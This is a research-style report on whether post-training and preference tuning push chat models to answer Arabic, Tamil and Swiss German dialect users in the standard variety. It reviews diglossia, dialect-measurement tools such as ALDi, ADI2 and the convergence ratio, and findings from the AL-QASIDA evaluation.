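# Does Preference Tuning Flatten Register and Dialect in Diglossic Languages?

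## Diglossia and the training of chat models

Arabic speakers grow up with a local dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal variety used in newspapers and lectures, at school. When they write to a chat model in dialect, it often answers in MSA. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim et al., 2024), an evaluation of language models in Arabic dialects, includes a conversation that one of the researchers held in Egyptian Arabic with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researcher opened with a casual Egyptian greeting and got a polite reply that was mostly in MSA. When the researcher asked why it was using MSA, GPT-4o began its answer with three words of Egyptian and then returned to MSA. It later suggested, entirely in MSA, continuing in Egyptian. Only the seventh reply was mainly in dialect.

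This tendency is not limited to GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025) reports that ALLaM, a model built mainly for Arabic, reliably understood dialect but still tended to answer in MSA or in a hybrid formal style.

Does training cause this, and if so, which part of it? The suspicion falls on preference tuning, the stage at which a model learns from judgments that one answer is better than another. That suspicion contains three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

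- Models default to the standard variety. The replies of a finished model to dialect requests are enough to test this.
- Post-training increases the default. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. A test has to set the base model beside the assistant made from it.
- The preference stage is responsible. A test needs copies of the same model saved after every stage.

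A model could default to MSA because most of the Arabic it learned from was MSA, not because of post-training. Or post-training could create the default before anyone collects preference judgments. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, point out that neither studying closed models nor comparing a base model with its finished assistant can show which stage creates the default. They followed ten families of open models whose developers had published every post-training stage, but they did so in English, which is not diglossic in the sense that Arabic is.

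### Two varieties in one community

Ferguson (1959) introduced the word into English in *Diglossia* to describe communities that use two varieties of one language for different purposes. He based the concept on Arabic, Modern Greek, Swiss German and Haitian Creole, and added that Tamil "fits the definition exactly". He defined diglossia as a relatively stable situation in which a community has, besides its everyday dialects, a second variety that differs greatly from them and has strict, codified rules and a large, respected written literature. People learn this second variety mainly through formal education and use it for most writing and formal speech, but no part of the community uses it for ordinary conversation. Ferguson named the two varieties H and L, for high and low; this report calls them "standard variety" and "dialect".

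The two varieties have sharply separate uses. The standard is appropriate for sermons, parliamentary speeches and news broadcasts, and dialect for talk with family and friends. People in all four communities will read a newspaper aloud in the standard and then discuss it in dialect. Someone who uses the standard while shopping risks ridicule, as does an outsider who gives a formal speech in dialect.

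A typed chat with a machine fits this scheme badly because it is both writing, which favors the standard, and conversation, which favors dialect. An MSA reply to an Egyptian greeting is therefore odd but not clearly a mistake. The user's choice of dialect is the best clue to which kind of exchange they have in mind.

Ferguson found that speakers of diglossic languages considered the standard more beautiful, more logical and better suited to important thoughts than their everyday dialect, even when they had a poor command of the standard. Many preferred to hear a political speech in the standard even when they would have understood it better in dialect. Educated Arabs often told him that they never spoke dialect, though they spoke it constantly. In any training method that asks people which of two answers is better, a rater who speaks dialect all day may still favor the answer in MSA.

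People also learn the two varieties differently. Adults speak dialect to children, and children speak it to one another. Children learn the standard later, at school, through rules and examples to imitate, and Ferguson thought speakers almost never became as comfortable in it as in dialect.

Diglossic languages differ from English mainly in who has the standard as a mother tongue. According to Schiffman (1999), in *Ferguson's original formulation*, nobody does under diglossia, whereas part of the population does in a language that merely has a standard and some dialects. Millions of people, for instance, speak Standard English at home. A finding about how training treats African American English may well carry over to Egyptian Arabic, but the social facts behind the training data are different, so applying the finding there needs an argument.

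### Dialect and register

Register is the level of formality a speaker chooses for a situation. In English, a writer can change register without changing variety. "Sorry, can't make it tonight" and "I regret that I am unable to attend" are both Standard English. Ferguson described English formality as a continuum. "Purchase" is stiffer than "buy", but people write and say both.

Diglossic languages have pairs of words with the same meaning, one for each variety. The standard Arabic verb for "see" is *raʾā*, and the dialect verb is *shāf*. Ferguson reported that *raʾā* never occurred in ordinary conversation and *shāf* never occurred in normal written Arabic. If a newspaper quoted a remark containing *shāf*, it printed *raʾā* instead. One such word is enough to mark a whole sentence as belonging to one variety. The varieties also differ in grammar. Classical Arabic marks three cases on the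 noun, and the dialects mark none.

In Arabic, a change of register usually brings a change of variety. A developer who wants polite, professional answers can therefore end up with a model that answers in MSA, without ever having considered dialect. It is then hard to tell whether training made the model more formal or less dialectal. In English, register and variety can change separately, so Kou and colleagues could write the same requests in several dialects and, as a control, in informal and formal Standard English. Arabic has no close equivalent of the informal control, because MSA sounds pedantic in casual talk.

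Formality is strongly but not completely tied to the classical variety. Ferguson described a spoken Arabic for semiformal occasions that adds much classical vocabulary to a colloquial base and drops most case endings, so a reply can be respectful and still be in dialect.

### Arabic, Swiss German and Tamil

The distance between the varieties can be large. Robinson and colleagues give this example, "I want to tell you something very good", in which the three versions do not have a single word in common:

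| Variety | Arabic script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | أريد أن أخبرك بشيء جيد جداً | urīdu an ukhbiraka bi-shayʾin jayyidin jiddan |
| Egyptian | عايز اقلك حاجة كويسة أوي | ʿāyiz aʾullak ḥāga kwayyisa awi |
| Jordanian | بدي قولك اشي كتير منيح | biddi ʾullak ishi ktīr mnīḥ |

They picked the sentence to make the point, but in longer passages the varieties share most of their vocabulary, as Ferguson noted. This is one reason a short text can be hard to assign to one variety.

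Arabic, Swiss German and Tamil all have this kind of split, but they differ in ways that affect what a model can learn, including whether anyone speaks the standard natively. Nobody speaks MSA natively, and Robinson and colleagues add that many people with little schooling are not proficient in it, so a model that answers only in MSA serves them worst. Literary Tamil has no native speakers either. *Literary and Colloquial Tamil Dialect Identification* (Nanmalar, Vijayalakshmi and Nagarajan, 2024), a study of software that tells the two forms of Tamil apart in recorded speech, describes it as a written form that dropped out of oral use long ago. Swiss children learn Standard German at school, but people across the border use it in everyday conversation. A model can therefore learn informal Standard German from its training text and may answer a Swiss user in the right register but the wrong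 variety, which is much less likely to happen in Arabic.

A model can only learn a dialect that people write down, and here the three languages are far apart:

- **Swiss German.** The usual summary, as in Swissinfo's *English and other foreign languages on rise in Switzerland*, is that German-speaking Swiss speak dialect and write standard German. Private messages are the great exception. Andreeva (2022), in *Communication 2.0*, studied WhatsApp messages by young people in Switzerland and found that they conducted their daily written communication mainly in dialect. The messages came from a collection that Swiss linguists gathered in 2014 and describe in What's up, Switzerland?'s *The Corpus*. Private chats of this kind do not normally end up on the open web.
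- **Arabic.** Dialect has a public written life. Robinson and colleagues could draw on existing collections of tweets from 21 Arab countries and of song lyrics by artists from 18.
- **Tamil.** Nanmalar and colleagues found literary Tamil all over the internet and colloquial Tamil hard to come by. It entered literature only a few decades ago, through novels and short stories, and some of the authors who use it drift back into the literary form.

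None of the dialects has a spelling that everyone follows. Colloquial Tamil has no standard orthography or grammar, and each writer works from a personal idea of it. For Arabic, researchers have devised a spelling convention named CODA. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, a set of guidelines for building dialect collections with the help of language models, gives the example of a Gulf Arabic writer's *chinna*, which CODA changes to *kinna*, so the spelling no longer shows the local pronunciation. In What's up, Switzerland?, linguists likewise added normalized forms to part of the dialect messages. Such conventions help researchers, but people typing messages don't have to follow them. Inconsistent spelling gives a model fewer examples of each form, since one dialect word may appear in five forms where the standard word has one. Zaghouani also warns that language models may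 treat such variation as error and that automatic clean-up tends to push text toward the privileged variety. This warning is based on linguistic argument, not measurement, and the risk it describes arises before training begins.

The languages also divide differently by prestige. MSA is prestigious as the modern form of the language of the Qur'an, and literary Tamil has a literature that goes back many centuries. Arabic and Tamil dialects have little prestige by comparison, but Swiss German has plenty. People of every social class speak it, including at work. De Boer, in *English the fourth most common language in the Swiss workplace, data reveals*, cites official figures for 2022 in which 62.6% of people in Switzerland reported using dialect at work and 33.6% standard German. Ferguson had earlier observed that Arabs found the standard artificial in casual conversation, while the Swiss felt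 that using it there was a kind of disloyalty to the community. If these attitudes persist, the same formal reply from a chat model would sound stilted to users in Cairo and foreign to users in Zurich.

### How a chat model is trained

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and train a model to predict each word or word fragment from the text before it. This produces the base model. Pretraining uses more human writing than any later stage, but people wrote that text for each other. Robinson and colleagues think it likely includes many Arabic dialects. A base model has not been trained to act as an assistant. Given a question in Egyptian Arabic, it produces a plausible continuation, which may be an answer in Egyptian Arabic, another question or the same question repeated.

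Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as instruction tuning, comes next. The model continues to predict words, but now on example requests followed by good answers. Hired writers compose some of the answers, others come from older datasets, and today other models generate many of them. The model learns to answer in whatever variety the example answers use. If the examples pair dialect requests with MSA answers, the model learns directly to switch to MSA. If they contain no dialect, it learns what an assistant sounds like from MSA alone. Robinson and colleagues say that the human-labelled data in use is typically MSA and that newly collected data commonly has an official tone, but they offer this as grounds for a hypothesis and do not count the examples.

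Preference tuning starts from comparisons. The model produces two answers to a request and a judge, either a person or another model, picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score *r*. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B:

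P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the judges' choices as closely as possible. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that SFT produced. The judges' preferences affect the chat model only through the scores. If the judges lean toward MSA, even slightly and without noticing, the reward model can learn that lean and apply it to millions of answers that no person reads. When both answers in a comparison are in MSA, the judge cannot choose dialect, so the comparison gives no information about which variety the judge prefers.

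Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The ten model families that Kou and colleagues followed all use DPO, so a company that trains a reward model on its own raters' choices could get different results at the preference stage.

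Many recent models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, whether code passes its tests, or whether a reply keeps to a required length. People write the problems and the checks, but nobody rates the wording. A program that checks only for the correct number gives the same reward to a solution in Egyptian Arabic as to one in MSA, so any change of variety at this stage would have to be a side effect.

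## How dialect and register in a reply are measured

An Egyptian reader can usually tell at a glance whether a reply is in Egyptian Arabic or MSA. Comparing models or stages of training requires judging thousands of replies, so researchers use software for most of them. The tools measure different things, so two of them can give the same reply very different scores without either being wrong.

### Dialect identification

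An Arabic dialect identification system identifies the country, or sometimes the region or city, whose dialect a text is written in. *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (Keleg and Magdy, 2023) reviews how developers label the text they use to train these systems. One way is to collect tweets from people who have tweeted from the same place for ten months and label the tweets with that place. This mislabels tweets written in Egyptian dialect by an Egyptian who lives in Kuwait. Another way is to ask people to label the text, but they tend to attribute too many sentences to their own dialect.

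The larger problem is that each sentence gets only one label. "Where is the station?" comes out as the same two words, *wēn il-maḥaṭṭa*, in twelve countries from Tunisia to Oman. If the label is Syria and the system answers Jordan, the evaluation counts an error, though the sentence is good Jordanian Arabic. Keleg and Magdy worked out how much this lowers the best accuracy that any system can expect. If P₁ is the percentage of sentences valid in only one dialect, P₂ the percentage valid in two, and so on, the ceiling is

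P₁ + P₂/2 + P₃/3 + …

because a system can only guess which of the valid dialects the label names. If 40% of the sentences are valid in two dialects and the rest in one, even a perfect system will average only 60 + 40/2 = 80%.

They then examined a real system, which they had trained on tweets from 18 countries. Its predictions matched the labels for 50.7% of a separate test set. Native speakers of seven dialects checked 490 sentences that, according to the labels, the system had wrongly assigned to their own dialect. About 66% of these were not errors, because the sentence was valid in the dialect the system had predicted.

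In *NADI 2024* (2024), the organizers of a yearly dialect identification contest replaced the single label with a list of all the countries where a sentence is valid. One of their sample tweets, a prayer in pure MSA, is labeled with eight countries. The list of places where a text would pass as local therefore doesn't show whether the text is in dialect.

### Dialectness

Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2023), in *ALDi*, treat dialect as a matter of degree. ALDi stands for Arabic Level of Dialectness, which they define as the extent to which a sentence diverges from the standard language. It runs from 0 for MSA to 1 for strongly dialectal text. They illustrate the idea with four ways for an Egyptian to write "the man cheered us":

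| Level | Arabic script | Latin letters | What makes it dialectal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | أسعدنا الرجل | asʿadanā r-rajul | nothing |
| Low | الراجل أسعدنا | ir-rāgil asʿadna | the word order and the form of "man" |
| Medium | الراجل بسطنا | ir-rāgil basaṭna | also a dialect verb whose root exists in MSA |
| High | الراجل شهيصنا | ir-rāgil shahyaṣna | also a dialect verb whose root does not |

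A system that only sorts sentences into MSA and dialect puts the last three in the same class.

The scores are based on labels from human readers. Keleg and colleagues used 127,835 sentences from the websites of an Egyptian, a Jordanian and a Saudi newspaper, most of them readers' comments. At least three people had labelled each sentence as Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), a little dialectal, mixed or mostly dialectal. Keleg and colleagues converted these labels to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and averaged them for each sentence. One comment that switched between MSA and Egyptian received 1/3, 1/3 and 1, which averages 0.56. The third reader may have imagined the MSA words with an Egyptian pronunciation, which Arabic spelling allows. Agreement among the readers was moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

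Keleg and colleagues then trained a model to predict the average for new text. Its typical error on unseen comments and articles was 0.18, compared with 0.49 for a system that could output only 0 or 1. An error of 0.18 is large for a single reply but matters much less in an average over hundreds of replies.

Some errors are systematic, however, so averaging does not remove them. The MSA sentence "Do not say the truth" scored 0.00 when addressed to a man and 0.13 when addressed to a woman. "The girl is saying the truth", also in MSA, rose from 0.12 to 0.26 when the subject came before the verb, an order that MSA permits and Egyptian prefers. A training stage that changed only a model's usual word order could therefore slightly change its average dialectness score.

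Long replies are also hard to score because a short stretch of dialect can raise the score of the whole reply to a level that a consistent, moderately dialectal reply might also get. Robinson and colleagues published a conversation in which GPT-4o began a reply with three words of Egyptian and continued with eleven words of MSA. The whole reply received a dialectness score of 0.64. When they scored the parts separately, the Egyptian part got 0.93 and the MSA part 0.09, which would average about 0.27 if weighted by length. Scoring each sentence separately, as the tool was built to do, would show where the reply switches to MSA.

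Dialectness is also different from formality. Keleg and colleagues scored speeches by three Arab presidents, which were all formal but varied in dialectness. In his last speech during the Tunisian revolution, President Ben Ali announced that he would use "the language of all the Tunisians" and switched from MSA to Tunisian Arabic. He kept many formal terms, which is probably why many of his sentences got intermediate scores. A model that became more formal while staying in dialect might get lower dialectness scores for the same reason.

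The idea is not specific to Arabic. Keleg and colleagues suggest extending it to Swiss German, which would require new human labels.

### ADI2

Used alone, a country classifier would credit an MSA reply with being Egyptian, and ALDi would credit a Syrian reply to an Egyptian user. Robinson and colleagues combined the two in a score they call ADI2. They start from the probability that a reply is both dialectal and from the requested country, and split it into two factors:

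P(dialectal and Egyptian) = P(dialectal) × P(Egyptian)

The first factor is the reply's ALDi score. The second is the probability that a country classifier assigns to Egypt, whether or not Egypt is its top answer. Using the probability reduces the single-label problem, since a reply that could be Syrian or Jordanian gets partial credit for either.

If a model's reply to an Egyptian user has a dialectness of 0.8 and a 0.7 probability of being Egyptian, it scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. An MSA reply with a dialectness of 0.02 correctly scores close to zero (0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018), even if the country classifier gives Egypt a probability of 0.9, perhaps because the text mentions Cairo.

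Robinson and colleagues also report a regional version of ADI2, the macro-score. They add up the probabilities of all countries in the same region (the Maghreb, the Nile Valley, the Levant or the Gulf) before multiplying by dialectness. For example, a reply to a Syrian user might have a dialectness of 0.8 and probabilities of 0.30 for Syria, 0.25 for Lebanon, 0.20 for Jordan and 0.15 for Palestine. Its ADI2 is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, but its macro-score is 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72. A gap like this suggests that the reply is in the right regional dialect but the classifier cannot distinguish the dialects of neighboring countries.

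The derivation has a weak point because ALDi measures how dialectal a text is, not the probability that it is dialect. A score of 0.5 means the text is about halfway between MSA and full dialect. An ADI2 of 0.56 is therefore a position on an index rather than a 56% chance that the model got the dialect right.

The product also assumes that a text's level of dialect is independent of its country of origin, which appears not to hold for the newspaper comments. Keleg and colleagues found that comments readers could not tie to one dialect were more often only slightly dialectal, since a text with few dialect words offers few clues to its origin. A mildly dialectal reply can therefore lose points twice, once for its low level of dialect and again because its origin is harder to identify. Reading the classifier's output as the probability of Egypt *given that* the text is dialectal avoids this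 assumption and suits a classifier with no category for MSA, but it does not solve the first problem.

An ADI2 score of 1 is also an unrealistic target. In the GPT-4o conversation, the researcher's own messages had a dialectness between 0.81 and 0.98, and the reply that finally satisfied the researcher had 0.75. ADI2 then multiplies dialectness by a country probability, which can't raise the score. ADI2 is more useful for comparing models on the same requests than for judging one model against a perfect score.

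A model can also get a high score without writing anything useful. Base models often repeat the request, so Robinson and colleagues delete any copy of it before scoring. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) pushed two Arabic models toward dialect by adding a dialect signal to the models' internal activations. As they strengthened the signal for Moroccan Arabic, ADI2 kept rising, but another language model acting as judge rated the text's quality lower. Anyone who uses such a score as a training reward has to guard against rewarding poor text.

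### The convergence ratio

A model that wrote Egyptian to everybody would do very well on ADI2 with Egyptian users, yet it would not be matching anyone. Matching is a response to the user, and measuring it requires a comparison. Kou and colleagues built one for English:

1. They write each request in two versions with the same content, one in a dialect and one in Standard English, and have the model answer both.
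2. They remove quotations from the replies, along with any run of four or more words that also occurs in the request. A model that merely repeats the user's phrase earns nothing.
3. In what remains, software counts the places where a dialect feature occurs, such as *ain't* or *y'all*, and the places where it could have occurred but the standard form stands instead.

The feature density of a text is the share of these opportunities that the writer used:

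density = dialect forms / (dialect forms + standard forms that could have been dialect)

Without this division, a long reply would look more dialectal than a short one simply because it has more room. The convergence ratio then compares two gaps:

convergence ratio = (density of replies to dialect requests − density of replies to standard requests) / (density of dialect requests − density of standard requests)

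If the dialect requests have an average density of 0.60 and their standard versions 0.05, while the replies to them have 0.12 and 0.01 respectively, the ratio is (0.12 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.11 / 0.55 = 0.20. The difference between the replies is therefore a fifth of the difference between the requests. A ratio of 0 means that the user's variety made no difference, and a negative ratio means that dialect users got less dialect than users who wrote in the standard variety.

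A ratio of 1 does not guarantee a good match. Replies at 0.95 and 0.40 to the same requests would also give 1, even though dialect users would get something close to caricature and Standard English users would get dialect they never used. The ratio alone cannot detect over-accommodation, which is using more dialect than the user did. When Kou and colleagues tested a remedy, they therefore also reported how dense the dialect in the replies was compared with the user's writing, and how much dialect appeared in replies to Standard English users. Another of their measures, the matching bonus, applies to training updates rather than replies.

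The subtraction makes the ratio fairly robust to counting errors. A panel of annotators confirmed only 6 of 14 dialect features that the software had found in ordinary replies, but such false hits were about as common in replies to the standard versions, so they largely cancel out. In replies to requests for dialect, the software and the panel agreed on 28 of 30 items.

Kou and colleagues count a feature only if the software finds it in no more than 2% of replies to Standard English requests, which keeps the list of features narrow. For African American English, this rule excluded two of the best-known features, the missing *is* or *are* and the missing *-s* in "she keep", because the software reported them in more than half of those replies. The five remaining features were *ain't*, *y'all*, multiple negation, *done* for completed actions, and *finna* or *gon* for the future. A model that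 matched its users only by dropping the *-s* would therefore score zero. For British spelling and for Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, many replies offer too few opportunities for dialect forms, so the researchers measure dialect forms per 100 words instead.

### What an Arabic version would require

Paired requests would be the easy part to prepare. The test set of Robinson and colleagues already includes the same sentences in both MSA and several dialects, and native speakers translated its instructions into eight dialects. Adding MSA versions of those instructions would complete the pairs.

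The list of features would take more work, because someone has to identify the places where a dialect form and an MSA form compete. It could start with the five contrasts between MSA and Egyptian on which Keleg and colleagues tested their model: the ongoing present, the future, the passive, negation and negative commands. "She will say" is *sa-taqūl* in MSA and *ha-tʾūl* in Egyptian, so the two forms compete at every verb in the future tense. Software would have to find these places despite inconsistent spelling and missing vowels. Without its prefix, the verb is written the same way in both varieties, so counting it as either would be a guess. Native speakers would then have to check how often the software reports dialect in plain MSA.

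The filter for copied text would also need adjusting. Arabic attaches words such as "and" and "the", and many pronouns, to the neighboring word, so three Arabic words can hold as much as six English ones. A filter that only catches copied phrases of four or more words would miss a copied three-word phrase.

A rougher version could use ALDi scores in the formula instead of the features. If the two sets of requests scored 0.90 and 0.05 and their replies scored 0.36 and 0.02, the ratio would be (0.36 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.34 / 0.85 = 0.40. Some of ALDi's quirks, such as its sensitivity to word order, would partly cancel because they affect both sets of replies. A reply in Syrian dialect to an Egyptian user would still count as a match unless one used ADI2 scores for Egypt instead.

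### Literary and spoken Tamil

The available tool for Tamil is simpler. In *IruMozhi*, Prasanna and Arora (2023) trained classifiers that label text in Latin letters as literary or spoken. They picked 499 sentences from the Tamil Wikipedia and had two people from the city of Salem rewrite each one in their own spoken Tamil. They chose Latin letters because people mostly write spoken Tamil that way online, and they used a program to convert the literary originals to Latin letters.

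All the classifiers were right about 99% of the time on sentences held back from training. Prasanna and Arora then tested them on another collection of literary Tamil, which had been transliterated into Latin letters by hand. XLM-R, a multilingual language model they had fine-tuned for the task, correctly labeled 81.5% of it as literary. For simpler classifiers that count words and letter sequences, the figure ranged from 2% to 91%, depending on their settings.

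Spelling is the likely reason. In the training data, a program had spelled every literary sentence and a person had spelled every spoken one, so a classifier could succeed by telling the program's spelling from people's. Prasanna and Arora anticipated this and added spelling variants, which helped only partly. If the XLM-R classifier were used to score a chat model, it might label close to a fifth of the model's literary replies as spoken, and the model would appear to match its users better than it does. Spoken replies in Tamil script could be mislabelled as literary, because a program would have to convert them first and its spelling resembles that of the literary training sentences.

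The label is also binary, so a reply in literary Tamil with spoken verb endings must be classed as either literary or spoken. No score comparable to ALDi measures how close such a reply is to spoken Tamil.

The classifiers are more reliable for rough estimates over large collections. Prasanna and Arora ran them on 50,000 lines of Tamil web text in Latin letters, and XLM-R labelled 23% of the lines as literary, so spoken Tamil seems to be the more common variety in that script.

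### Language models and people as judges

Researchers can ask a general language model to grade the replies instead of training a special classifier. Elozeiri and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave it the request, the reply and the name of the target dialect, and it graded dialect authenticity, coherence, fluency and MSA formality from 1 to 5. Eight Arabic speakers, two for each of four dialects, graded 7,200 replies on the same scales without knowing which model had written them.

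The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and small disagreements count less than large ones. For dialect authenticity, the judge's agreement with the average of the two human grades was 0.783, about the same as the 0.760 between the two humans, though an average is slightly easier to match than one person's grade. For MSA formality, the judge's agreement with the average was 0.660, and the humans' agreement with each other was 0.673. Agreement was far weaker on coherence (0.275) and fluency (0.144).

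Elozeiri and colleagues conclude that the judge is a reliable stand-in for people, noting that its fluency grade was within one point of theirs for 85% of replies. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most replies got high fluency grades from the human raters anyway. Their figures support the conclusion for dialect authenticity and formality, but not for the quality of the writing. Their own results for Fanar, an Arabic model, show what can go wrong. These are the average grades for its Moroccan replies before and after they added the dialect signal:

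| Grade (1–5) | Human raters | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect authenticity | 1.46 → 3.26 | 1.07 → 3.90 |
| Coherence | 3.70 → 2.53 | 3.89 → 4.07 |
| Fluency | 3.86 → 2.18 | 3.87 → 4.21 |

The human raters and the judge agreed that the replies had become much more Moroccan. The raters also found them far less fluent and harder to follow, while the judge graded them slightly better than before.

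Judging register is difficult even in English. Kou and colleagues showed their panel 40 pairs of replies and asked which reply in each pair was more formal. For 25 pairs, the panel answered that the two were about the same. Of two language models given the same pairs, one gave that answer three times and the other never did. Models like these will report differences in formality that people do not notice. For the other 15 pairs, a formula that counts parts of speech matched the panel's choice only 9 times, and a model trained to rank formality matched it 12 times.

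In Arabic, a formality scale can mix up register and variety. The MSA formality scale that Elozeiri and colleagues used runs from "very colloquial or dialectal" to very formal MSA, so a respectful, professional reply in Egyptian Arabic has no proper place on it.

Researchers check other measures against human ratings, but these also depend on the scale. Robinson and colleagues consider language models less accurate judges of varieties with little data, so they asked two speakers of Egyptian Arabic and one of Syrian to rate 50 replies per model instead. On their five-point scale for dialectal fidelity, 5 means the text is highly typical of the requested dialect, and 4 means a native speaker could have written it but it has no marked dialect features. An ordinary, natural message may well deserve a 4, so the scale slightly favors replies with marked features. The country classifier in ADI2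 has the same bias because distinctive words raise its confidence.

### Fidelity, matching and fluency

These instruments measure three abilities, each of which a model can have without the others: writing a dialect on request, adopting the user's dialect without being told to, and writing the dialect well.

Kou and colleagues tested an English model, OLMo-2-7B, after preference tuning, both by telling it to reply in African American English and by writing to it in that dialect. When told to use the dialect, the model produced its features at 57% of the rate found in authentic text. When users wrote in the dialect without asking for it, the figure was below 1%. The choice of prompt therefore determines whether the model appears fairly capable in the dialect or hardly uses it.

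Robinson and colleagues run two tests for Arabic. In the first, the request is in English and names the dialect to reply in. In the second, the request is in dialect and doesn't say which variety to use. They score both with ADI2, which therefore measures how well the model follows an instruction in the first test and how well it matches the user's dialect in the second.

Diglossia also complicates the unprompted test. Two of its eight instructions are to rewrite a sentence for general audiences and to draft an exam question in essay format. An Egyptian teacher who asked in dialect for an exam question would probably expect it in MSA, yet ADI2 counts an MSA answer as a failure, so a model that always chose the appropriate variety would not get the highest score.

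More dialectal replies are sometimes less fluent. Robinson and colleagues compared their raters' grades for fluency and dialectal fidelity in replies that the models produced without intervention, and found no model whose fluency fell significantly as its replies became more dialectal. But when Elozeiri and colleagues forced Fanar to reply in Moroccan dialect, its fluency dropped by more than a point and a half.

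## What happens in Arabic

### The AL-QASIDA test

AL-QASIDA tests how well language models understand and write Arabic dialects. Its scores date from 2024, but *IDIOLEX* (2026) still applies the test to models, using the evaluation set of AMIYA, a shared task for dialectal Arabic.

Robinson and colleagues tested nine models on the dialects of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Palestine, Sudan, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco, two from each of the four main dialect regions. They tested both the base model and the assistant built from it for Cohere's Command-R, its larger Command-R+, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The other three models were GPT-4o and two models specialized in Arabic, AceGPT and SILMA. Three of the four researchers worked at Cohere.

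They built the dialect requests from existing sentences taken from everyday travel phrases, wiki sites, tweets and song lyrics. They used 100 sentences of each kind per dialect, though not every dialect had all four kinds. They paired each sentence at random with one of the eight translated instructions, such as "Reply to this thread" or "Write a story beginning with this line". For example, an Egyptian tweet could become a request to reply to it, written entirely in Egyptian Arabic. They used these requests to test what models do by default.

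The test's English prompts name a dialect for the reply, so they show how well models can write in a dialect when told to. The prompts come from three collections, including one of real users' ChatGPT prompts. Robinson and colleagues scored the replies with ADI2, which is high only when a reply is in dialect and resembles the Arabic of the right country.

### Most replies are in MSA

When the request was in dialect, the best models were the Command-R+ base model and both versions of Llama 3.1, followed by the Command-R base model. GPT-4o, AceGPT and the finished versions of the two Command models did worse, and SILMA came last. Almost all scores were below 0.5. Most models scored below 0.2 even in Egyptian and Moroccan, and in the hardest dialects no model scored above 0.2 with any kind of text.

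The models did even worse when the requests were in English. GPT-4o was the only model to score above 0.13, and it did so in only half of the dialects. AceGPT, Llama 3.1 and the base models could not do the task at all.

A low ADI2 score can mean that the reply was in MSA or in the wrong dialect. Usually it was in MSA. Across replies, ADI2 correlated with dialectness at 0.91 for dialect requests and 0.99 for English requests. Some of that correlation is built in, because dialectness is one of the two factors in ADI2. But if models had often answered Egyptians in Syrian, many highly dialectal replies would have had low ADI2 scores, and the correlation would have been weaker. When Robinson and colleagues read the replies, they found that most were pure MSA, with an occasional one in dialect.

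Little in the requests predicted those exceptions. The choice of dialect explained 12% of the variation in scores for dialect requests and 13% for English ones, and the choice of model explained 4% and 7%. The instruction, the kind of text and the length of the prompt hardly mattered. More dialectal requests tended to get more dialectal replies (a correlation of 0.31). Requests with little dialect almost never got a strongly dialectal reply, but strongly dialectal requests got anything from pure MSA to full dialect, so a user who writes broad Egyptian can't count on an Egyptian reply.

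GPT-4o's use of dialect was unstable even within a single chat. In the 14-turn Egyptian conversation, the dialectness of its seven replies was 0.19, 0, 0.64, 0.30, 0, 0 and 0.75. The jump to 0.64 came after the researcher asked for Egyptian, but dialectness fell back to 0 within two replies. When the researcher later complained that perhaps GPT-4o was not very good at Egyptian, it replied entirely in MSA. The researcher then quoted three of its MSA words back to it and told it to speak Egyptian from now on. It responded with a whole paragraph of casual Egyptian about books, travel and films, so it had been able to write Egyptian all along. However, several of the researcher's own messages use *ʿam*, the Levantine marker for an ongoing action, where an Egyptian would use *bi-*, and this may have made the dialect harder to match.

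### Understanding and fluency

Robinson and colleagues conclude that models understand dialect better than they produce it. Part of their evidence is that models scored higher when translating from dialect into English than in the other direction. That comparison is unreliable because the score measures overlap with a reference translation. Egyptian Arabic, unlike English, has no fixed spelling, so a correct translation into it can lose points for spelling words differently from the reference. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, warn that such scores can substantially undervalue good dialect translations.

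The human ratings are better evidence. Raters found that Command-R+ and GPT-4o wrote fluent Arabic and did what users asked, but mostly in the wrong variety. A model that carries out a request written in Egyptian Arabic has understood it, even if it replies in MSA.

The models were also poor at translating between MSA and dialect. Their translations often scored barely higher than the untranslated original, and sometimes lower. The overlap problem applies here too, but a model with good command of both varieties should still score higher than a copy of the original.

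Models lost no measurable fluency when they wrote dialect, but the study could easily have missed a moderate loss, because it had only 50 rated replies per model and the finished models wrote so little dialect.

### Does post-training cause it?

Robinson and colleagues suspected that post-training makes models reluctant to write dialect, and the three pairs of models allow a rough test. For both Command models, which come from the same company, the base version matched the user's dialect better than the finished assistant. Llama 3.1 showed no clear loss, since its base and finished versions both ranked among the best. The researchers conclude only that post-training can bias models against dialect.

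Part of the base models' lead may come from continuing or repeating the prompt rather than answering it in the same dialect. For a base model, the most likely continuation of Egyptian Arabic is more Egyptian Arabic, so it can score well without answering the request. The raters found that the Command-R+ base model often repeated the prompt, followed requests poorly and wrote less fluently than the finished version. Robinson and colleagues deleted copies of the prompt before calculating ADI2, but copies with a few words changed could have remained. The raters' dialect scale didn't necessarily penalize copying either, so copying may also have raised the base model's rating. A fairer comparison would count only replies that do what the user asked.

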